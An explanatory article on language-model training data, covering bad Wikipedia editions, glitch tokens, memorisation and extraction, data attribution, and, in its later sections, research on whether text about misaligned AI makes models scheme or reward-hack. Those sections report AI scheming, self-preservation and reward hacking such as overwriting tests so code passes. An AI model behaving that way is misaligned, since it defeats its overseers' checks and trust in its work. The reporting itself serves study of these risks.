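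Other Wikipedia editions have grown through automation. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) checked every edition except the English one for text in the wrong script and for identical or nearly identical pages. Their filters removed 29% of the documents but only 12% of the characters, because most of the discarded pages were short. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. Bots had produced 99% of that edition, according to an earlier estimate. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of which contained only the word for "Reference".

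A small Wikipedia edition can still be good. Of the languages with the least data, 113 were in the researchers' best quality group, while Swedish and Vietnamese were in the second worst. The filters would probably have failed to catch most of the Scots articles, because they used the right alphabet and were not copies of each other.

Machine translation creates the same difficulty, because it can produce thousands of distinct pages in the right alphabet. In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but according to the committee's decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some came from experimental translation programs and later ones from tools such as Google Translate, and the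 only active administrator had to keep deleting nonsense. The committee decided to move what was left to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps editions that are not ready to stand alone.

Wikipedia is one of the worst sources available for a Greenlandic corpus, and good text exists elsewhere. The law requires the government to publish everything in both Danish and Greenlandic, and the newspaper Sermitsiaq has printed its articles in both languages since 1958. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that the company Media Catch built a translation tool, which Masaana Egede of Sermitsiaq says works well.

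Editors have also acted against machine translation elsewhere on Wikipedia. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors found errors added by AI translations and restricted several contributors whom an outside party had paid to produce them.

By contrast, Nawat, spoken mainly in El Salvador, gained an official Wikipedia in January 2026, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). The edition had spent 16 years in the Incubator, much of that time dormant, until volunteers revived it with outreach and technical training.

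### What the bad pages did to models

There is good evidence that models trained on these pages, but much less evidence of how the pages affected them. *ParaNames* (2022) notes that the Scots text was part of the training data for Multilingual BERT, a widely used early language model. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) advises caution with any data or tools built on the Scots edition before volunteers began cleaning it up in autumn 2020. Correcting the website does not correct copies downloaded earlier. Neither paper measures how the false Scots affected a model.

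To test the effect of low-quality pages, Tatariya and colleagues trained two small models for each of 50 languages, one on the whole Wikipedia edition and one on the filtered version, then compared how well they sorted texts by topic. Most scores differed by less than five percentage points. Filtering raised the Cebuano score by 12 points but lowered the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, by the same amount. Acehnese had only about 13,000 articles before filtering, and the filters removed over half of them.

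When the researchers instead adapted a larger model already trained on many other languages, filtering raised the Acehnese score by 8 points. Bad pages may therefore be better than nothing for a model trained from scratch but hinder one already trained on other languages.

In a separate check, models trained on randomly selected articles did worse on average than models trained on a filtered set of the same size, so the discarded pages were less useful than typical ones. But these tests cover sorting and reading comprehension, and the models could not generate text. A model could recognise that a Scots article is about football and still write Scots badly.

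The Greenlandic case raises the possibility of a feedback loop, in which people use a poor machine translator to write Wikipedia articles and developers then train the next translator on the errors. The committee documented the first step, and Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. It is unknown whether translation into Greenlandic got worse as a result.

### Why repeating the good text has limits

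*Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) showed that repeating a small, reliable source does little to change the makeup of a large corpus. The project's Romanian corpus holds 92.4 billion words, with 88.9% from web pages and 0.031% from Wikipedia. Rotaru included ten copies of Wikipedia and three copies each of some legal and parliamentary collections, but Wikipedia's share rose to only 0.302%, and web pages still made up 87.9%.

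If a source's original share is *w* and the developer includes it *k* times, its new share is

*kw* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*w*)

as long as nothing else changes. For Romanian Wikipedia to reach 3%, *k* would have to be about 100. Earlier research that Rotaru cites found that repetition does little harm up to four passes and is clearly damaging beyond sixteen. Even at sixteen passes, Wikipedia would make up only about 0.5% of the mixture.

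Rotaru mainly hoped to dilute text with missing accents. Romanian uses accents to tell words apart, as in *fată* ("a girl") and *fata* ("the girl"), but about a fifth of the corpus had almost none. The extra copies reduced that share from 20.77% to 20.56%. Strict filtering worked much better. One web collection had no accent-free text left after a filter kept only lines with all five accented Romanian letters, but the filter discarded so much that the collection then made up only 8.2% of the corpus.

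Rotaru concludes that improving the web text matters more than repeating Wikipedia. This conclusion rests on arithmetic and can't be tested by comparing the Neurograf base models, since they were all trained on the same mixture. It applies mainly to languages with plenty of web text. In a language where the Bible and Wikipedia are nearly all the available text, repeating either one adds no new vocabulary or subjects.

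The final training stage used only the African news translations, so other text did not dilute them, and three passes were enough.

### Language coverage and scheming scores

Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model might also behave worse in languages with less text. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (July 2026), Truong, Panda and colleagues looked for this effect in scheming, which means secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate.

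Researchers tested one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in six languages using an automated auditing tool called Petri. One AI model set up scenarios and talked to Qwen, and another rated the conversations from 1 to 10 for various kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers averaged five of these ratings. The average was 34.2% higher for the four languages they treated as medium- to low-resource than for Chinese and English, which they treated as high-resource.

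| Language | Average of all five | Self-preservation | Average of the other four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese | 2.06 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| English | 2.08 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Spanish | 2.63 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Arabic | 2.64 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| Portuguese | 2.65 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Vietnamese | 3.16 | 4.40 | 2.86 |

Self-preservation accounts for just over half of the gap, and without it the difference shrinks to 18%. That rating may also rest on very few conversations. The scores are all close to multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each averaged five whole-number ratings.

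The reported significance is also too strong. Truong and colleagues got a p-value of 0.039 by shuffling the 30 individual scores between the two groups, but the five scores for each language are not independent. Shuffling whole languages is a fairer test. There are 15 ways to choose two languages out of six, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067. Chinese and English had the two lowest averages, so the result reaches that minimum, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

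It is also unclear how much text Qwen had in each language, because its developer has not published the figures. The researchers estimated them from reports on related models. Calling Spanish a medium- to low-resource language is hard to defend. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a multilingual model, lists all four languages from the second group among its 20 high-resource languages. The web corpus it used had 406 million documents in Spanish and 58 million in Arabic. Yet the two languages have almost identical average scheming scores. If scheming fell steadily as coverage rose, Spanish should have scored well below Arabic, unless Qwen's corpus had a very different balance.

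Translation could also explain some of the differences. An AI model translated the scenarios, and language teachers checked samples only in Chinese and Spanish. The researchers acknowledge that the AI judge may also have been stricter in some languages than in others. All six languages have text from many independent writers, so the experiment did not test a language like Ghomálá', whose largest available collection of text is the Bible.

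## Memorised forum text and how it is traced to its source

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a set of strings that ChatGPT and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, often failed to repeat when asked. The models instead returned a different word, broke off or avoided the question. One string, made of question marks and hyphens, led GPT-3 to insult Watkins.

Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) traced several of the strings it discusses to r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and davidjl123 are usernames from the community's leaderboard. According to the programmer Simon Willison, davidjl123 had 163,477 posts there, and in June 2023 GPT-4 still misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

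### How a username became a token

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 had 50,257 entries. Developers usually build the vocabulary beforehand by running a method called byte-pair encoding on a sample of text. The method starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A username that appears next to a hundred thousand comments can therefore become a single token, just as a common word does.

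The developer then trains the model, often on different text. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, a token's input embedding changes almost only through the text the token occurs in. If the training text contains few or no counting threads, the username's embedding stays close to its random starting values, and the rest of the model does not learn to use it. When someone later types the username, the model receives nearly meaningless numbers.

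The r/counting usernames probably followed this path, but it isn't certain where OpenAI got them. One reader suggested that the text sample used to build the vocabulary included Reddit comments, and that OpenAI later filtered out comments without much text. Another reader found the usernames on GitHub, in the code that updates the leaderboard. The names seem to have appeared at least occasionally in the models' training data, because ChatGPT sometimes treated them as numbers.

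Many of the other strings also came from narrow sources. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology*, Rumbelow and Watkins went through a list of 140 and traced ten to the space game Kerbal Space Program, and others to Minecraft logs and the code behind an online dress shop. Another group came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. This group included three tokens for the Japanese word "thirty-one", which a reader linked to an old in-game promotion for the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

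In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such under-trained tokens automatically. One sign is a very small input embedding, because some training methods steadily shrink the embeddings of tokens that never occur. The other is an output embedding close to those of tokens known to be unused, because training lowers the probability of every token that is never the right answer and so moves their output embeddings in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

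The method was checked on OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. Of the 49,575 tokens put through the repetition test, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 whose embeddings looked most suspicious. The embeddings also correlated with how often each token had occurred in training, from almost never to billions of times. So if a company publishes a model's weights but not its corpus, outsiders can still estimate roughly how often a username or product name occurred in training, provided it is a single token.

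SolidGoldMagikarp was a confirmed token for GPT-J and Phi-2, whose developers reused GPT-2's vocabulary with different training text, but not for GPT-2 itself. GPT-J had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 49 for a medium-sized GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its vocabulary from its own training corpus, had only 10.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that such tokens still occur in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers asked models to repeat every token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17.17% of the tokens failed at least one test, and in Qwen3.8-27B, 11.86% did. This category is much wider than Land and Bartolo's, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Some failures do affect answers. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome", a single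 token, as a game about building forts. Replacing each failing token with several better-trained tokens that spell the same characters fixed an average of 85% of the failures across ten models.

Training data can also over-represent some kinds of text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found prominent clusters of objectionable vocabulary in the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that its training text contained a lot of such material. A model may be able to reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs often enough in the training text.

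### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. Researchers normally use 50 tokens as the prompt and require the next 50 to match exactly, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Fifty tokens are 25 to 40 English words, depending on the text and the tokeniser.

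Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this test to find out what makes memorisation more likely. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from The Pile, the models' public training corpus. They chose the main sample of about 500,000 passages so that heavily repeated text was as well represented as text with only a few copies. The percentages of passages memorised are therefore much higher than they would be for typical text, but comparisons between them are informative.

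A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies in the corpus, and the extractable share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900 copies. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Someone checking whether a model has memorised a forum thread may therefore need to have most of the thread already.

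Larger models are also better at guessing, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 similar ones from entries dated after the model's cutoff. The model reproduced ten-token endings for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token endings, it succeeded on 0.74% of the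 training passages and on a single later one, which turned out to repeat text from the training data.

Five-word matches are weak evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper that reported fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books. The experiment gave each model detailed summaries of a book's excerpts, generated 100 attempts per excerpt, and counted every run of five or more words that matched anywhere in the book. For a book with 300 excerpts, this produces 30,000 attempts, or about 100 times as much text as the book. Phrases like "two cups on the table" can easily turn up by chance in that much text. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real memorisation. On a technical forum, five matching words would be even weaker evidence, because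 anyone who describes the same repair has to name the same parts.

The best evidence of large-scale memorisation comes from books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word when simply asked, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

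Cooper and colleagues measured how much of several books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, comparing each book with a later one by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of a third novel, *Killer Instinct*. Most of the memorised text is very unlikely to appear in an answer. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other passages were so unlikely that, at a thousand attempts per second, producing one would take several times the age of the universe.

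Famous novels have many copies and quotations online, so these results can't be applied to a small forum. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of one. The test would be straightforward if the forum were still active, because researchers could compare posts from before the model's cutoff with later posts on the same board. They would first need to remove any old text that the later posts quote. Cooper and colleagues had to do this when they compared *The Hunger Games* with a book that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

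### Why forums produce so many copies

On most forums, a member can quote an earlier message with one click. A useful paragraph may then appear in the original post, in a dozen replies, and in later threads where members paste it for newcomers. Other websites sometimes copy whole threads, and the forum may show the same post at several addresses, such as the thread page and a printable version.

Deduplication removes only some of these copies. A filter that compares whole pages keeps two threads that quote the same paragraph if the rest of their text differs. Some developers also delete exact repeats of 50 or more tokens wherever they occur. That catches a long quotation, but not one that a member has shortened, corrected or partly rewritten.

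In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested how much such near-copies add to memorisation. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, placed ten copies of each in a public-domain book, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then measured how well the model's predictions separated the planted passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

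| Copies of each passage in training | Score |
|---|---:|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in nearly all | 0.68 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in nearly all | 0.87 |
| Ten, all identical | 0.90 |

Changing four tokens in a hundred made little difference to the model, but if the changes were spread evenly through the passage, the copies got past a filter for 50-token repeats. The passages were nonsense-like text that a model had written for the purpose, and the training was a short extra round on a small model. Ordinary forum prose in a full pretraining run could behave differently.

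Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) summarises later work by the same group, which found that a copy with 10% of its content changed has 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy. If such effects simply add up, twenty lightly edited quotations of a repair guide would have the same effect as 12 to 16 exact copies.

Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in The Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. They did not break this down by type of website, so it is unknown whether forums have more near-copies than other sites. If they do, a model is most likely to reproduce the forum text that members paste most often, such as a pinned guide or a standard warning.

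### Searching the corpus for the same words

Memorisation tests start from a known document, whereas data attribution starts from a model's output and estimates which training documents produced or shaped it. The simplest method is to search the training corpus for the words in the output.

Scanning trillions of tokens for a phrase would be far too slow, so the search engine infini-gram keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "leaking backup battery" occurs are then next to each other. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. With 4.6 trillion positions in one list, this would take about 42 steps.

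Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo models through their complete training data, which comes to 3.2 billion documents for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Their program works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot continue past the end of a sentence or begin in the middle of a word.
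2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or unusual. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten extracts from the training data for each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, along with extracts from the same document.
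5. It ranks the documents by how well their keywords match the question and answer together.

The first step needs only one lookup for each starting word. If the corpus doesn't contain the answer from that word onwards, the search ends at the point in the sorted list where that text would have been. The entry just before or just after that point shares the longest opening with that text. For 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the slowest part of the process took about 4.5 seconds.

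Liu and colleagues show how this can help check facts. An OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The program found those words in the training data and gave the address of the original page, so a user could judge whether the site was reliable. The documents it finds are often only loosely related to the question. On a scale from 0 to 3, a language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average.

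In another of their cases, a story by the model contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", which the program matched to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is well known from the first Hobbit film, so the model could have learned it from many other pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared. The same would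 happen if a chatbot reworded a forum's repair tip.

### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions estimate how much the model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less, so they don't depend on shared wording. They estimate this because nobody can afford to test billions of documents by retraining the model without each one.

The estimate relies on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for every weight in the model, and it shows how the penalty on a piece of text would change if that weight increased slightly. Let *g*(*d*) be the gradient for a training document *d* and *g*(*a*) the gradient for an answer *a*. The influence of the document on the answer is then approximately

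influence = *g*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

The superscript T means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. *H* is a table of curvatures, which describes how sharply the total penalty on the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the influence is positive, giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

Curvature can change which document has more influence. Suppose a model has two weights, and the answer's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (4, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). Without *H*, A scores 4 and B scores 2. If the curvature is 8 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing by these gives 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so B has four times as much influence as A. A lot of other training text already constrains the first weight, so one more document can hardly change it. On a niche subject, few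 documents may constrain the relevant weights, so a single forum post could have much more influence than it would on a popular subject.

The full table of curvatures for a model with 32 billion weights would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to compare. Liu and colleagues considered influence functions impractical for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so they searched for matching words instead. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the total penalty, which is only roughly true for large language models.

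### Searching by gradient

Gradient-based retrieval treats the calculation as a search problem, which takes less computing power. A program computes the gradient for each training document, compresses it from billions of numbers to a few thousand, and stores the result. To trace an answer, the program compresses the answer's gradient in the same way and finds the most similar stored gradients. TRAK (2023) is one such method. TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to pretraining.

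Attribution methods are difficult to test because nobody knows the true influence of each document. For the test in *TRAK*, researchers trained an existing model further on a set of abstracts and picked out the facts that it got right only after this training. They then scored each attribution method on how well it retrieved the abstracts that stated those facts.

This is a reasonable test of whether a method can find supporting evidence, but the document that states a fact isn't always the one that most influenced the answer. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main finding of Chang and colleagues on pretraining. Highly influential passages often did not state the fact in question, although the gap between influence and factual support narrowed as models and training grew larger.

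A method can fail the test with abstracts because it found the documents that actually changed the answer. To say where an obscure composer was born, a model has to identify the answer as a town and give the right town a high probability. Passages about other composers from the same region could help with both, even if they never mention this composer. A page that states the birthplace may add little if the model has already learned it from earlier copies of the page.

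A document's influence also depends on when the model processes it during training. Nishida and colleagues measured how far individual passages moved the weights of the Pythia models towards their final values. Literary text tended to contribute more early in training, and scientific and technical text more later. Near the end, 8–10% of the sampled passages moved the weights away from their final values. A calculation based only on the finished model can miss such changes, so some methods add up gradients from copies of the model saved during training.

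The best attribution method can depend on the task. Nishida and colleagues cite a comparison that found this when it tested methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts.

### Tracing an answer about an old synthesiser

Suppose someone asks an OLMo model why a discontinued synthesiser keeps losing its saved sounds. The model answers in 200 tokens that the backup battery leaks onto the memory board, and that the owner should replace both. OLMoTrace would keep ten stretches of this answer, preferring those with the lowest scores. It scores a phrase by multiplying together each token's share of the corpus. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus score 10⁻¹⁰, while five that each make up 0.01% score 10⁻²⁰. OLMoTrace would therefore keep a phrase with rarer words, such as "leaks onto the memory board", ahead of a stock phrase such as "the first thing to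 do".

Suppose the phrase occurs in 310 documents, 300 on one enthusiasts' forum and ten on other sites. The program shows only ten extracts, chosen at random, so there is about a 72% chance that all of them come from the forum. A user might then conclude that nobody else had written about the problem. Infini-gram can count and locate every occurrence, so the whole list is worth getting.

The next task is to find out how many sources the 310 documents represent. Perhaps 280 of the forum pages quote one post from 2009, and six other sites copied it. That leaves 24 documents to read. If one of them is the manufacturer's service manual, the claim has much better support than the other 309 documents give it. If all 24 depend on the same post, the important question is whether its author had opened the machine and seen the leak.

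None of this establishes that the model got its answer from the forum. Researchers could prompt the model with 50 tokens of the 2009 post to see whether it can continue the text, and use a similar model trained without the forum as a control. To look for a cause, they could rank training documents by their influence on the answer. The top result might be a general article about leaking batteries in old electronics that never mentions this synthesiser.

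The most convincing test would be to delete all 310 documents, along with any that make the same point in other words, and train the model again. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia questions, though they removed the documents for many questions at once. If the new model's answer was still the battery, the general articles were enough to produce it. If its answer was a software fault instead, the original answer depended on the deleted documents. Neither result would show whether the battery is actually at fault, which could only be settled by looking inside the synthesiser.

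### When the training data is secret

Every step in the synthesiser example requires the training corpus. Most companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't search it, count the copies of a post or train a model with that post removed. They also can't calculate influence, which requires both the documents and the weights. The companies can do all of this themselves. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has access to the training data, so a company could use it in its own routine checks.

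An outsider can still give a closed model the start of a forum post and see whether it produces the rest. A long match, clearly longer than those the model produces for comparable new posts, is strong evidence that the post or a close copy was in the training data. It can't show which copy the model learned from. The tester also has to make sure the model isn't searching the web, because it could be copying the live page.

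The model may have memorised the post even if it doesn't reproduce the rest. Carlini and colleagues' results show that a longer prompt might have worked, and companies train their chatbots not to recite memorised text. Many interfaces return only text, without the probabilities that would reveal weaker signs of memorisation.

Website owners can plant a "copyright trap" to detect whether a model has trained on their site. The trap is a unique passage repeated across the site, possibly where visitors can't see it. If a later model assigns the passage a much higher probability than similar ones the owner never published, it was probably trained on the site. Shilov and colleagues used near-copies of the passage so that deduplication would not remove them. Their test requires the model's probabilities, and it can't show whether a particular answer came from the site.

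## Writing about misaligned AI and the models trained on it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. For years, much of the detailed discussion of this problem took place on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers. This writing is about AI itself, unlike posts about synthesisers or software libraries, so it could affect how a model trained on it behaves as well as what the model knows.

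### How much of the writing is on LessWrong

A few sites plausibly supply most of the detailed discussion of alignment, but nobody seems to have counted alignment text by website in an open corpus. A count by web address would be misleading because Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong and on a mirror site called GreaterWrong.

Other sites also publish this kind of writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote test questions about misaligned AI for *Alignment Pretraining* using sources that included 53 documents from the AI company Anthropic's blog, 33 from the safety group Redwood Research's blog, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and podcast transcripts.

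The size of LessWrong is easier to establish. A dataset by Harley-ml, *lesswrong*, has 26,517 posts containing 96.4 million tokens. Another dataset, *lesswrong 260509*, also includes the comments on each post. Only some of the posts are about AI, and even all 96.4 million tokens would make up only about 0.02% of a 500-billion-token corpus.

### How a description could become a behaviour

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave worse because they were trained on text about AI behaving badly. If a prompt describes an AI assistant that is about to be shut down, a pretrained model predicts what the assistant would do next, based partly on the text about AI in its training data. Post-training replaces many of these predictions, but they may persist in situations that the post-training examples don't cover.

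The hypothesis depends on a model being able to turn descriptions into actions. Suppose many articles mention that a certain chatbot always answers in German, but none contains a German answer. A model trained on the articles might still answer in German when told it is that chatbot. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant fact was in the training text and is not in the prompt.

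Tice and colleagues take the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" from a 2025 essay by Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

### Documents that describe reward hacking

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a preliminary test of the idea, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They studied reward hacking, a common kind of misbehaviour in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write code that passes a test might replace the test with one that always passes.

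The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. The two sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained examples of it. The researchers then trained pretrained models on one of the sets and gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

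In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after training on the first set of documents, and fell to 3.5% after training on the second set instead. In Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The documents had a stronger effect on the models' written reasoning. The share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set. It also rose to 2.2% with the second, possibly because some of those documents argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward.

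More serious cheating remained very rare. After a round of training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

Realistic post-training removed most of these effects. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or close to it. Deception returned to its normal level in all but one version, where deceptive reasoning was still slightly raised, at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some of these could be chance. Hu and colleagues expected more of the effects to disappear under a full commercial post-training process, which combines methods they tested separately.

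But the documents may have left a tendency that ordinary tests did not detect. In another experiment, post-training reduced reward-seeking to very low levels, and the researchers then trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. All the models began to cheat more, but those trained on the first set of documents sought rewards substantially more often than the others.

Most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training on the documents, which is less text than LessWrong's posts contain. This doesn't show that LessWrong has a similar effect, because every document was about the same habit of the same model, and training on them came after the rest of pretraining, with no other text mixed in.

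### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis from the start of pretraining. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The second stage, called midtraining, comes before post-training.

The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered web text. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove most of the text about AI. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts described AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

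The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effects would carry over.

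The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. It includes two more models that were trained on the synthetic documents only in a short extra stage of one billion tokens after midtraining. The last column shows results for the main questions when an instruction tells the model it is an AI assistant.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
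|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left as it was | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

Adding documents about good behaviour throughout lowered the rate by 36 percentage points, and 29 points of that difference remained after post-training. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points, of which about 10 remained.

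The evidence that descriptions of bad behaviour make a model worse is weaker. Adding them throughout pretraining raised the rate by only six points on the main questions and barely changed it on the held-out ones. After post-training, this model did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Adding the same kind of documents at the end instead raised the rate by 29 points, but only about six or seven of those points remained after post-training. Web text about AI is spread throughout pretraining, so the first experiment is closer to what happens in practice.

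The 45% rate for ordinary web text is also hard to interpret. With two options, a model that guessed would choose the bad one half the time. This model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position in the list. The researchers averaged over both orders, which stops this from favouring either option but pulls the rate towards 50%. Part of the 45% may therefore reflect confusion rather than an inclination to behave badly. The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

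Better ordinary training may work about as well as adding the documents. The researchers also tested OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two open models of similar size that hadn't been given these documents. Under the same instruction, they chose the bad option about 13% of the time. They differ from the experimental models in many other ways, so the comparison is rough.

### Larger models and longer tasks

A model with 6.9 billion parameters can't carry out the long, independent tasks in which misalignment would matter most. Choosing an option in writing is also different from acting on it. Hu and colleagues found some evidence that the effect is stronger in larger models, since the documents about reward hacking increased reward-seeking reasoning more in those models. The rate of reward hacking followed a less clear pattern and did not rise at all in the second-largest model.

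In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers repeated part of the Tice study with larger models. They trained one model on 230,000 of the documents about bad behaviour, about 340 million tokens, and another on documents about good behaviour. A third skipped this step. All three then trained extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might hide the differences. The differences persisted on the multiple-choice questions and in several kinds of conversation, but did not carry over consistently to tests in which the models acted as agents. So the effect isn't limited to small models, but it is uncertain how much it matters for an agent that works on its own.

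### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

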